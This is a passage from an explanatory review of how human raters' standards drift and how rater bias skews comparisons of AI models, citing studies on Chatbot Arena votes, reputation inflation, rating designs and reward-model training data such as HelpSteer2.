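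Abdulmumin and colleagues emphasize another explanation, the time between different annotators' labels for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Later batches took longer because they overlapped with the annotators' tests and assignment deadlines. But the gap between annotators grew along with the time since training, so the data can't easily separate the two effects. It is also unclear why labelling at the same moment would help people who work independently. With so many tweets labelled almost simultaneously, the annotators may have been working side by side and talking, even though the software hid their labels from each other. Repeating the training halfway through for some annotators would be a better test of forgetting.

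### Criteria that take shape during grading

Raters may also need to look at outputs to learn what they want from them. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Their nine participants used EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. In the example task, the model had to find and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, graded outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the automatic checks matched their grades.

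As participants graded, they wanted to add criteria when they came across new types of failure, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. Another participant realized partway through that it was unclear whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet mentioned it only as the hashtag #Nike. Several participants went back to change earlier grades.

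A constant offset can't represent drift that affects only some answers. If a rater first requires every entry in an answer to be a proper noun and later requires only most of them to be, answers with a few other entries get higher grades, while fully correct and fully wrong answers keep theirs. Adding or subtracting a constant would make those unchanged grades less accurate. The later standard may also be better, in which case the early grades are the ones to redo.

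Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would stabilize with more time, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. The sessions were too short to test this, since they allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool. Participants were also designing their own evaluation, so they had more freedom to change the criteria than a rater who receives a finished rubric.

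A finished rubric may not prevent the problem, though. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people used given criteria to evaluate chatbot answers over several rounds. In the first round, they mostly read the answers literally. In the second, they paid more attention to references and tended to judge credibility by the number of sources. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

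### Classroom observers who did not converge

Long studies show whether these changes fade with experience. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2015) analyzed two years of scores for the lessons of 458 middle-school teachers. Because rising scores could have come from better teaching or more lenient observers, the paper estimated separate trends for teaching quality, the observers' average severity, and each observer's own severity.

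The observers' standards changed a great deal, while teaching quality changed little. The drift was largest during an observer's first days of scoring, which suggests that a rater's earliest scores deserve particular suspicion. It continued for nearly two years, and the estimated differences between observers grew. This counts against the hope that raters will settle on the same standard if they do the job for long enough.

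The trends still added modest variation compared with the overall differences between observers, their errors on particular lessons, and unexplained noise. Correcting only for drift would leave most of the error in place.

### Stable scores in large tests

Raters' standards change much less in large school tests. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarizes work by Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, who followed a test in several American states from 2016 to 2018. They compared raters' scores with expert scores for the same answers. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, and the scoring of short English answers became slightly more severe. Essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students' results was less than one point on scales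 that spanned 432 to 582 points.

That result concerns students' final scores, each of which combines many answers, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Individual raters may have drifted more than the result suggests.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) examines 1,329 raters who scored short English answers from 0 to 2 in 2017. Supervisors mixed answers with known expert scores into the ordinary work, which produced 644,670 scores to check. On average, a rater's score was about 0.16 points away from the expert score, and this distance barely changed over the days of scoring. Fatigue also seems to have had little effect, since raters on the evening shift were only 0.012 points further from the expert scores than raters on the day shift.

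The study also reports significant day-to-day variation in individual raters' accuracy. Its model gives each rater a straight-line trend over time, and letting these trends differ clearly improved the fit, so individuals probably changed in different ways. But a straight line cannot represent daily ups and downs, so the ones in the fitted values may just reflect which answers a rater scored that day.

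A rater's accuracy can stay the same while their standard changes. The study measured the size of each error but not its direction, so a rater who moved from one point too severe to one point too lenient would look unchanged.

### Why the findings differ, and where AI evaluation fits

Training and monitoring probably explain part of the contrast. The raters in the 2022 study learned a specific rubric, studied example answers for every score and practised with feedback. To qualify, they had to match the expert score on at least seven of ten answers. About 5 per cent of the answers they scored after that had a known expert score, which supervisors used to find and correct inaccurate raters. Such correction repeatedly brings raters back to the training standard, which should limit forgetting and drift.

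The task also affects how much a rater's standard can change. There is little room for change when a rater scores a short answer from 0 to 2, and more when an observer has to sum up a whole lesson in which many things happen at once.

Drift also moves the average score less in a larger pool, as is true of fixed offsets. Suppose raters share the work equally and drift independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. The average will typically move by about 0.14 points with 1,329 raters and by 2.5 points with four. No study here varied training, monitoring, task and pool size separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

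Many AI evaluations look more like the classroom study on these measures. In the studies by Huang and colleagues and by Jafari and colleagues, only three or four raters judged open-ended qualities such as originality and empathy. WMT has hundreds of raters, which should reduce the effect of independent drift on its averages, but its 100-point scale still allows each rater's scores to shift a lot. A developer could get closer to school-test conditions by requiring raters to qualify and hiding outputs with known scores in their work. Even then, each new model may produce kinds of answers that the raters' training examples didn't cover, so the criteria may have to change.

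Turnover makes individual drift harder to manage. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity was unstable, so it was a poor guide to their severity the next year. The group was more stable when the same people stayed than when many newcomers arrived. AI developers who hire temporary raters for each project should therefore expect less stability, and a rater's offset measured in an earlier project may be out of date.

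## When all raters' standards shift together

Shared drift, unlike one rater's drift, doesn't make raters disagree with each other. Suppose three raters give a chatbot 58, 60 and 65 out of 100 in January, and 52, 54 and 59 in June. They agree exactly as well in June as in January, but their average has fallen by 6 points. A reader would naturally conclude that the chatbot got worse, even if the raters had only become stricter.

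Sometimes the chatbot did get worse, because companies can change the model behind a product name. To tell whether the chatbot got worse or the raters got stricter, an evaluator needs raters to score something they know hasn't changed.

### Why standards follow what people have seen

Two psychological theories hold that people judge a thing by comparing it with others they have experienced. Under either theory, raters who see the same improvements should shift their standards in the same direction.

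Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory is the simpler one:

judgment = stimulus − adaptation level

The adaptation level is an internal reference point, which *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* describes as the average of the stimuli in the context. According to *psychophysical research and map reading analysis*, the level combines all past and present stimulation, so people with different histories will judge the same thing differently.

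Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory also takes account of how the other items are spread out:

judgment = *w* × range value + (1 − *w*) × frequency value

range value = (quality − lowest quality) ÷ (highest quality − lowest quality)

frequency value = (rank from the bottom − 1) ÷ (number of items − 1)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is often near 0.5 in experiments. The table shows both theories applied to an output with a quality of 60, rated among four weak outputs and then among four strong ones.

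| Other outputs | Average of all five | Distance from average | Range value | Frequency value | Judgment (*w* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 70 | 44 | +16 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| 50, 80, 90, 100 | 76 | −16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

Range-frequency theory predicts that the same output will score almost 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 when rated among weak outputs, and about 2 when rated among strong ones. Real shifts should be smaller when raters have a rubric or remember outputs from outside the set.

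The theories give different predictions when the average stays the same but the ranks change. Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, asked students how far they would agree that feedback on their work was prompt if it arrived after each number of days in a list. Two of the lists averaged 36 days and ran from 9 to 63 days. A wait of 23 days was the second shortest in one list and the fifth shortest in the other, and students were less dissatisfied with it in the first. Rank can explain that difference, since the average and range were the same in both lists.

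The students in that experiment could see the whole list. In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues asked students what they believed happened at other universities, and the students' satisfaction depended on where they thought their own experience ranked. People may therefore judge a chatbot partly against systems they have only heard about.

A standard can also form quickly. In *Early impressions count* (Zhang, Kemp and Grace, 2026), 27 people sorted 30 numbers into five ordered categories, one number at a time. The average number in each category was much the same after five or ten numbers as after all 30. The screen displayed these running averages, which probably helped keep them stable. If raters of AI outputs behave similarly, those who start a project when the models are strong will begin with a strict standard.

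### Unchanged models on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of shared drift in AI evaluation comes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of frozen models, which were either dated versions that companies offer as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or models with published weights.

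They estimated a trend within pairs:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = the pair's own level + *b* × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own level, so the trend can't come from the site showing worse pairs later. The estimate of *b* was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1 per cent. For 2024 alone, it was 1.91 points a month.

A comparison without a regression gave a similar result. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and overall it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

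Multiplying 1.71 by the 15 months from May 2023 to August 2024 would exaggerate the total change, because the estimate mostly describes 2024, when voters cast 92 per cent of the votes. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, the share in August 2024 was 17.8 points above its May 2023 level, or about 1.2 points a month. Few pairs lasted all 15 months, so the 17.8-point total comes from joining many shorter, overlapping comparisons.

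Over the same period, the models on the site improved greatly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4 per cent of all votes in the first month and 20.6 per cent in the last. Someone who followed only that share would have concluded that chatbots had not improved.

### A higher bar and a stable ranking

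Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a threshold, the quality an answer must reach before the voter accepts it:

"both are bad" if the better answer's perceived quality < threshold

Suppose a voter thinks two answers are worth 5 and 7 and rejects any answer worth less than 6. The voter picks the second answer. If the threshold rises to 8, the voter rejects both but still thinks the second is better. A rising threshold can therefore increase rejections without changing which model people prefer.

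The votes of 2024 fit this account. The stronger model of the pair won 66.5 per cent of the votes that picked a winner, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Given the uncertainty in that trend, the share could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points over the 7.4 months of data, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, and the share of ties barely changed.

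The ranking was less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when raters had cast few votes on a small set of early models. The share also pools all pairs, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

A vote to reject both answers is not a numeric score, so the study doesn't show how far ratings out of 100 would have fallen. If the perceived quality of the better answer follows a bell curve, the rise from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent means the threshold for accepting it went up by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. That would be about 4 points on a 100-point scale if quality had a standard deviation of 15 points. But people could become less willing to accept an answer that they still score 60, and then numeric ratings would not change.

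### Did the voters change?

Harder prompts are the most serious alternative explanation, because the data don't include the prompts' text. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues had only the language, markers for code and mathematics, and seven difficulty tags that a language model had assigned by the same criteria throughout. Adjusting for all these lowered the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with no follow-up messages, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

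These results suggest that harder prompts are unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the tags are coarse. Even combined with prompt and conversation length, they explain only 2 per cent of the variation in votes within pairs. Chen and colleagues calculate that unmeasured differences between prompts would need 36 times the influence of the measured ones to account for the trend. That figure assumes a perfect description of the prompts would explain 2.6 per cent of the variation. If it could explain 10 per cent, the unmeasured differences would need only 2.7 times the influence.

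A frozen model can also give different answers if its host changes the hidden instructions or the limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models for such changes by looking at the length of their answers, and only 8 passed as stable. For pairs of stable models, the rise was 1.16 points a month, about a third less than the main estimate. Voters also rejected these models less often, however, and as a proportion of the average share of rejections, the rise is about 10 per cent a month for both the stable pairs and the main estimate. The smaller rise in points therefore may not mean that changes by the hosts caused part of the main estimate. The check could still have missed changes that affect an answer's content but not its length.

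The website's voting page also changed 56 times, according to the site's public code, and eleven of those changes were major. When Chen and colleagues measured the trend only within the periods between changes, it was 1.03 points a month using all 56 changes and 2.61 using only the major ones. Leaving out the last week, when traffic and rejections both jumped, gives 1.56 points. The direction of the drift is therefore clear, but its size is quite uncertain.

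If the voters became stricter, the same voter should reject more often over time. Among 24,508 voter identifiers active for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though this rests on only 11,642 votes. However, the identifiers come from network addresses, which several people can share, so the test may partly compare different voters with each other.

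Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones. With each later month of arrival, a voter's first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Perhaps later arrivals were already used to better AI elsewhere, which would fit Brown and colleagues' finding that standards depend on beliefs about the alternatives. A change in who visits the site could also produce this pattern.

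Together, the tests make it likely that voters became harder to satisfy, but they don't establish why. Voters may have raised their threshold or become better at noticing faults. Better models could plausibly have caused either change, but the average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the votes equally well.

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of exposure. Because the site, not the voter, chooses which models appear, they could check whether seeing strong models in one vote made the next verdict harsher, and they found that it did not. This result is consistent with adaptation-level theory, since one more encounter should hardly move a reference point built up over months, but it doesn't support the theory either. It would be much more informative to give people stronger or weaker AI for several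 weeks and then have them judge the same saved answers.

The votes also end in August 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, and the voters' standards may have kept rising, risen more slowly or levelled off.

### Correcting the drift with frozen pairs

If standards shift equally for all models, an evaluator can measure the shift on some models and subtract it from the results of others. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in rejections from the frozen pairs without it, then subtracted that change from the votes on its own pairs.

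Suppose voters reject both answers in 15 per cent of a model's comparisons in February and 23 per cent in July. If the rejection rate on the other frozen pairs rises by 7 points over the same period, the corrected rise is 1 point.

Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend.

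The correction removed about 86 per cent of the average drift, which is strong evidence that the models shared the drift but is not evidence that the voters caused it. If prompts had become harder for every model, rejections would have risen on all frozen pairs, and the correction would have removed that rise too. Chen and colleagues suggest saved pairs of prompts and answers as a stricter reference, because frozen models still receive new prompts.

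Removing the drift is not always desirable. If people now use chatbots for more demanding work, an answer that was good enough in 2023 may now be inadequate for them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two measures, one against a fixed standard and one against the current standard. A developer who trains a model on old and new judgments of acceptability also has to decide which standard to use, because the two sets of labels apply different ones.

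### Reputation inflation

Ratings on online labour markets have instead risen. In *Reputation Inflation* (2020), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large site where employers hire freelancers and rate them from 1 to 5 stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating grew from 33 to 85 per cent. Average ratings also rose in the four other online marketplaces for which they obtained data.

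Ratings could have risen because the freelancers were better, so Filippas and colleagues looked for other signs of how satisfied employers were. For a time, the site asked employers for a private rating that freelancers and other employers would not see. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4 per cent gave four or more stars in public, while hardly any employers gave a good private rating and a poor public one.

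To cover a longer period, Filippas and colleagues used employers' written comments. They trained a program to predict star ratings from comments written early in the site's history, then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016, the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the program predicted only 4.25 from the 2016 comments. They estimate that inflation accounts for the remaining 0.61 points, about two-thirds of the rise. Ratings also rose among employers who called the work "terrible", from an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 to 2.4 in 2015.

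The two-thirds figure is less certain than the direction. The same economists estimated at least 35 to 45 per cent in an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), and more than 50 per cent in the 2019 version of *Reputation Inflation*. All three estimates could be too low, because comments can inflate too. An employer who once wrote "good" may now write "great" about the same work.

### Why a low score becomes costly

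Filippas and colleagues explain the inflation by the harm that a bad rating does to a freelancer. Employers may feel guilty about this harm or fear an angry response. In their model, an employer who has received bad work gives an honest rating only if

*b* > *c* × Δ*w*

Here *b* is the benefit the employer gets from being honest, Δ*w* is the pay the freelancer loses from a bad rating, and *c* is the fraction of that loss the employer feels as their own. Honest ratings become rarer as a bad rating costs the freelancer more pay.

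This explains why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues propose that the rise is self-reinforcing. As high ratings spread, middling ones begin to look bad and do more harm, so employers avoid giving them too, and even higher ratings start to count as bad.

Their basic mathematical model doesn't contain this spiral, because it has only two ratings, good and bad. The spiral needs a scale with more steps, on which four stars can change from praise into criticism. It is still a plausible account of a five-star site. In the basic model, as more employers hide bad work behind good ratings, a good rating becomes less informative and the pay gap shrinks. In one illustrative example, Δ*w* is 0.36 when all employers are honest and 0.18 when none are.

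There is better evidence that raters are reluctant to give low scores that could harm the person they rate. In March 2015, the site announced that it would publish averages of the private ratings, updated only after five new ones so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which score. Private ratings began to rise, while the tone of the written comments changed little. The gap between actual ratings and those predicted from the comments grew by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. The effect is small, but it appeared even though employers were nearly anonymous, which suggests that many simply did not want to harm the freelancer. Filippas and colleagues also note that freelancers may have begun to ask for good private ratings once those ratings mattered.

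Clearer labels may slow the inflation. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) describes a randomized trial by Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari on an online labour market. Labels that reserved the top of the scale for exceptional work, such as "the best I have ever hired", significantly reduced inflated ratings. An employer can withhold that label from a competent freelancer without calling the work bad. Similar labels could help with AI outputs, but the meaning of "the best answer I have seen" would depend on the rater's experience and change as models improved.

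### What pushes a pool up or down

Raters have a reason to be generous when a low score hurts someone. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* notes that an Uber driver with less than five stars risks losing access to the platform. By contrast, raters on Chatbot Arena don't know which model they are judging, and no freelancer loses work when a rater rejects both answers. Filippas and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why product reviews, such as those on Amazon, tend to be less inflated and sometimes become more negative over time. Part of that decline also comes from a change in reviewers, because early buyers often like a product more than later ones.

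When better alternatives appear, raters raise their standards and give lower scores. If this is the main cause of the Arena drift, scores for unchanged products should fall fastest where the competition improves fastest. Chen and colleagues propose to test this prediction in other rating systems. AI would be an extreme case of such rapid improvement.

Practice could make raters either more generous or harsher. In O'Connor and Cheema's experiment, students rated short stories more generously as they gained experience. On Chatbot Arena, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than other votes in the same month. The results may differ because the models improved over time, while the stories on average did not. More demanding people may also vote more often.

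For paid raters who score anonymous AI outputs, the downward pressure is probably stronger, since they have little reason to protect a model and regularly see better ones. The balance could change if raters must justify low scores in writing but not high ones. Both pressures can also act at once and cancel out, so a steady average doesn't prove that raters' standards have stayed the same.

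## How rater bias distorts comparisons of AI models

Evaluators usually compare AI models by averaging the scores that raters gave each model's outputs. A rater's offset enters that average once for every score the rater gave, so its weight is the rater's share of the model's scores:

average score = quality + Σ (share × offset) + noise

The symbol Σ means a sum over all the raters, and quality and noise are now averages over the model's outputs. Collecting more scores reduces the noise but not the sum, which depends on how the raters divided the work.

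Suppose model A deserves an average of 6.0 and model B deserves 6.5. One rater scores every output a point too high, and another scores every output a point too low. If the lenient rater gives 80 per cent of A's scores but only 20 per cent of B's, the averages without noise are

A: 6.0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.6

B: 6.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = 5.9

A worse model can get a higher average if a lenient rater scores more of its outputs. Suppose a lenient rater gives model A an average of 7.0 and model B an average of 7.5, while a severe rater gives them 5.0 and 5.5. Both raters score B higher, but if the lenient rater scores 80 per cent of A's outputs and 20 per cent of B's, and the severe rater scores the rest, A wins by 6.6 to 5.9. If each rater scores half of each model's outputs, the difference in severity affects both models equally, and B wins by 6.5 to 6.0. With mirrored splits like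 80/20 and 20/80, A wins whenever the lenient rater scores more than 62.5 per cent of A's outputs.

A rater can score a larger share of one model's outputs than another's without anyone planning it. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* that many rating platforms don't limit how many items one person rates. If model A's outputs go online on Monday and model B's on Tuesday, whoever rates the most on Monday will have the most influence on A's average. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish corrected OpenAI's summary ratings for rater effects, the ranking of the models changed.

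### Crossed, random and confounded assignment

Subtracting A's average from B's gives

difference in averages = difference in quality + Σ (share of B − share of A) × offset + noise

An offset therefore distorts the comparison only if the rater gave a larger share of one model's scores than of the other's. In a crossed design, every rater scores outputs of every model. If each rater also scores the same number of outputs from each model, the shares match and the offsets cancel, even if the evaluator doesn't know them. The 80/20 example was crossed but unbalanced. An evaluator who knew which rater gave each score could still remove the distortion by comparing the models separately for each rater, since B leads by 0.5 with both raters.

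If each output instead goes to a randomly chosen rater, the shares will differ a little by chance. The offsets then add an error that has no fixed direction and shrinks as the number of outputs grows.

In a confounded design, the share of ratings each rater contributes differs systematically between models. For example, one company's staff might score model A and another company's staff model B, or the developer might bring in strict experts only for the newest model. Differences in how strictly raters score then bias the comparison. Repeating the study in the same way will reproduce the bias, so consistent results don't show that the comparison is unbiased.

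Randomly dividing the raters, rather than the outputs, is an easy mistake. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns five raters to each of two models, and the raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Each group's average offset has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √5, or about 0.36 points, so the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 0.36 × √2, or about 0.5 points. Rating more outputs does not reduce this error. The table compares this design with two better ones, assuming that noise, including differences between one model's outputs, has a standard deviation of 1 point.

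| How the ten raters share the work | Standard error, 500 outputs per model | Standard error, 5,000 outputs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater scores equal numbers from both models | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Each output goes to a random rater | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Five raters score A and the other five score B | 0.51 | 0.51 |

When separate groups of raters score each model, a model that is half a point better will lose about one comparison in six. Treating all the scores as independent in the usual statistical test also hides the problem. With 500 outputs per model, the estimated standard error would be about 0.08, and the difference between two equally good models would appear "significant" about three times in four. Reducing the true standard error to 0.1 would take 128 raters for each model.

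Riley and colleagues used real ratings to measure how much the assignment matters. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese translation systems, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three translators rated every system's version of each document. They simulated many smaller studies with the same design by picking different subsets of these ratings. They then checked, for pairs of simulated studies, whether every significant difference between systems in the first study was in the same direction in the second. The proportion of pairs that passed is the stable ranking probability.

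This probability was roughly twice as high for English-German when one translator rated every system's version of a document as when assignment was unrestricted. Giving each translator equal numbers from every system, but from different documents, produced much of the gain but usually not all of it. Equal numbers cancel the effect of a translator's general tendency to score high or low. Using the same documents also cancels the effect of a translator's strictness about a particular kind of text, and prevents one system from getting easier documents. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) likewise recommends using the same raters for corresponding sentences, and *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) used Riley and colleagues' design to reduce rater bias.

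For the same number of ratings, Riley and colleagues also got more stable rankings from rating many documents once than from rating half as many twice. In this study, the raters' offsets had already mostly cancelled, so the choice of documents was the larger remaining source of error. That is why extra documents helped, unlike the extra outputs in the example of the ten raters.

A stable ranking can still be wrong if raters share a preference for one model's style. A crossed design, in which every rater scores both models, cancels any bias that shifts both models' scores equally, but not this preference. If most raters like long answers, a crossed study will repeatedly favour the model that writes them. Three or four raters are also a small sample of preferences, no matter how many outputs they score.

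### Centrality and drift in a comparison

When raters use only the middle of the scale, crossing preserves the order of two models but not the distance between them. If all raters have a slope of 0.5, a true difference of 0.5 points becomes 0.25. Suppose the quality of each model's outputs and the noise in the ratings both have a standard deviation of 1 point. The effect size, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores, then falls from 0.35 to 0.22, so an evaluator would need 2.5 times as many outputs to detect the difference equally reliably.

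When raters score unequal shares of each model's outputs, centrality can also reverse the models' order. Suppose two models should get 7.5 and 8. A rater with a slope of 1 and no offset gives the first 7.5, while a central rater, who pulls every score halfway towards 5, gives the second 6.5.

Drift can distort a comparison even when one person scores everything. If a rater becomes more lenient by 2 points a week on a scale from 0 to 100, a model scored in week 6 gets 10 points more than an equally good model scored in week 1. The effect is the same as if two raters with different offsets had each scored one of the models.

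Developers usually test a new model after the old one, so drift tends to be confounded with the age of the model. Growing leniency raises new models' scores, while rising standards, like those of the Chatbot Arena voters, lower them and can hide real progress. Developers can remove this bias by mixing the two models' outputs and having raters score them in the same weeks. The bias remains if they reuse the old model's stored scores.

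### An improvement that a new reviewer hid

Zhang and Esposito found that a change of reviewers almost completely hid an improvement in Zara, the AI job interviewer of the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of Zara in 14 batches from March to August 2026. Zhang and Esposito averaged the scores for nine families of checks, such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure, into an index measured in standard deviations.

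Reviewer A worked on every batch, alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch, while a third reviewer scored only 47 recordings. In the batches A and B shared, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. Batch alone explained 1.4 per cent of the variance in the index, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2 per cent.

The raw index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but it rose by 0.102 a month after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers. Between 9 May, when A still worked alone, and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 and the raw average by only 0.13. Most of this difference came from B, who scored 112 of the 260 recordings in the 10 August batch, or 43 per cent, so B's severity lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34.

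Adding 0.79 to all of B's scores would not have corrected the results for each family, because B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations below A but conversation structure only 0.13 below. With B scoring 43 per cent of the recordings, latency would seem to get worse by 0.60 standard deviations even if the agent had not changed, while structure would seem to get worse by only 0.06. Over the whole period, the adjusted share of interviews that lost marks for latency fell from 28 to 11 per cent. Engineers who worked on whichever family had the worst raw score could therefore have chosen the wrong one. B also flagged critical failures, such as a session that dropped out, in 2.2 percentage points fewer recordings than A, so B was not stricter about everything.

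The adjustment assumes that the gap between A and B stayed constant. In the nine batches they shared, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would normally produce, but it had no trend. A's scores, taken alone, rose by 0.124 a month, so the improvement doesn't depend on the estimate of B's severity.

It depends on A's standard staying the same, and A may have become more lenient with practice, as the students did in O'Connor and Cheema's experiment. Applicants' support tickets offer a check that doesn't involve the reviewers. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. But the applicants changed too. Referrals brought in 79 per cent of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44 per cent for jobs posted in August, and the later applicants may have had different internet connections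 or complained less. The reviewers' overall impression of the interviews, scored from 1 to 10, showed no clear trend. The agent probably improved, but the evidence for how much is far weaker than the evidence that the new reviewer distorted the raw scores.

### Severity against discrimination

Raters also damage results when they become worse at telling good work from bad, an ability researchers call discrimination. In *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, Park (2011) simulated ten raters scoring essays on a six-point scale, with two raters per essay. A statistical model then used the scores to sort the essays into six quality categories.

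Changes in rater severity hardly affected how accurately the model sorted essays. It put about 84 per cent in the right category before the shift and about 82 per cent after it, whether raters became more lenient, more severe or a mix of both. Discrimination had a much larger effect, and accuracy rose from 62 to 84 per cent when its average doubled from 2 to 4 units. Park simulated only an increase in discrimination, but an equal decrease should reverse the gain in accuracy.

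Doubling discrimination was a much larger change than the shift in severity, however. A typical rater's severity moved by one unit, and neighbouring categories were four units apart, so the shift was only a quarter of a category. Park's statistical model also estimates where each rater places the boundaries between categories, so it can correct for severity before it sorts the essays. A raw average makes no such correction, and the interviewing agent is an example of what can happen without one.

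The simulation is more useful for judging which rating problems an evaluator can correct afterwards. If the records show who gave each score, and the raters scored some of the same outputs, the evaluator can estimate how much lower a severe rater scores and adjust for it. But scores from a rater who can't tell good outputs from bad ones contain little information to recover.

### Rating data in reward models

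The equation for a model's average also describes what a reward model learns from numeric ratings. Wang and colleagues trained the HelpSteer2 reward models to minimize the squared error of their predicted scores. The prediction that minimizes this error is the average score of similar answers, which includes their raters' offsets. If lenient raters scored most of the answers with lists, the reward model would learn to reward lists, and a chatbot trained on its rewards would write more of them. An offset that affects all kinds of answers equally does less harm, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which answer gets the highest reward.

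*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the dataset, used about 200 annotators, who scored each answer independently of the other answers to the same prompt. Annotators studied guidelines with examples for the scale and took a test on 35 sample answers, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. These steps can catch people who misunderstand the task, but Wang and colleagues did not adjust the scores for severity. Because only one annotator scored each answer, that person's whole offset went into the label.

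HelpSteer2 changed this by having at least three annotators score each answer, which reduces the effect of independent offsets. Each annotator also scored both answers to a prompt, so a constant offset cancels in the difference between the two scores. Each batch of prompts sent to the annotation company covered all topics evenly, which should also have kept any drift over the project from affecting some topics more than others.

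Wang and colleagues then filtered the scores by agreement. If the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more scored the answer, and the dataset kept the three scores that agreed best. The annotation company removed people who consistently disagreed with others. This filtering and other checks discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect agreement.

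That rise overstates the improvement in the ratings, because keeping the three closest of five scores raises agreement even if nobody judges any better. The filter can also change the label a lot. If five people give an answer 4, 4, 3, 1 and 1, the filter keeps the first three and the average goes from 2.6 to 3.7. The two low scores may come from severe raters, or from the only people who noticed a serious mistake. The filter also doesn't remove leniency that all the annotators share.

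An alternative is to estimate each annotator's offset and subtract it, but this would have been difficult with HelpSteer2. With about 1,000 annotators, the same people rarely scored the same answers, so there was little overlap for estimating who scored severely. Many other datasets don't record who gave each rating. *BA-DPO* (2026) corrects for annotators who favour a particular attribute, such as length, while a chatbot learns directly from people's choices between answers. The strength of the correction is set separately for each annotator, so the data must record who made each choice.

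Having raters choose between answers removes each rater's constant offset, but a bias the raters share can still enter the reward model. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters who work under the same stressful conditions and begin to prefer, for example, more emotional answers. If their preferences all shift in the same direction, collecting more choices makes the reward model learn the shifted preference more precisely. Training a chatbot to maximize that reward could then exaggerate the preference. The mathematics is sound, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect as a hypothesis and did not measure it.

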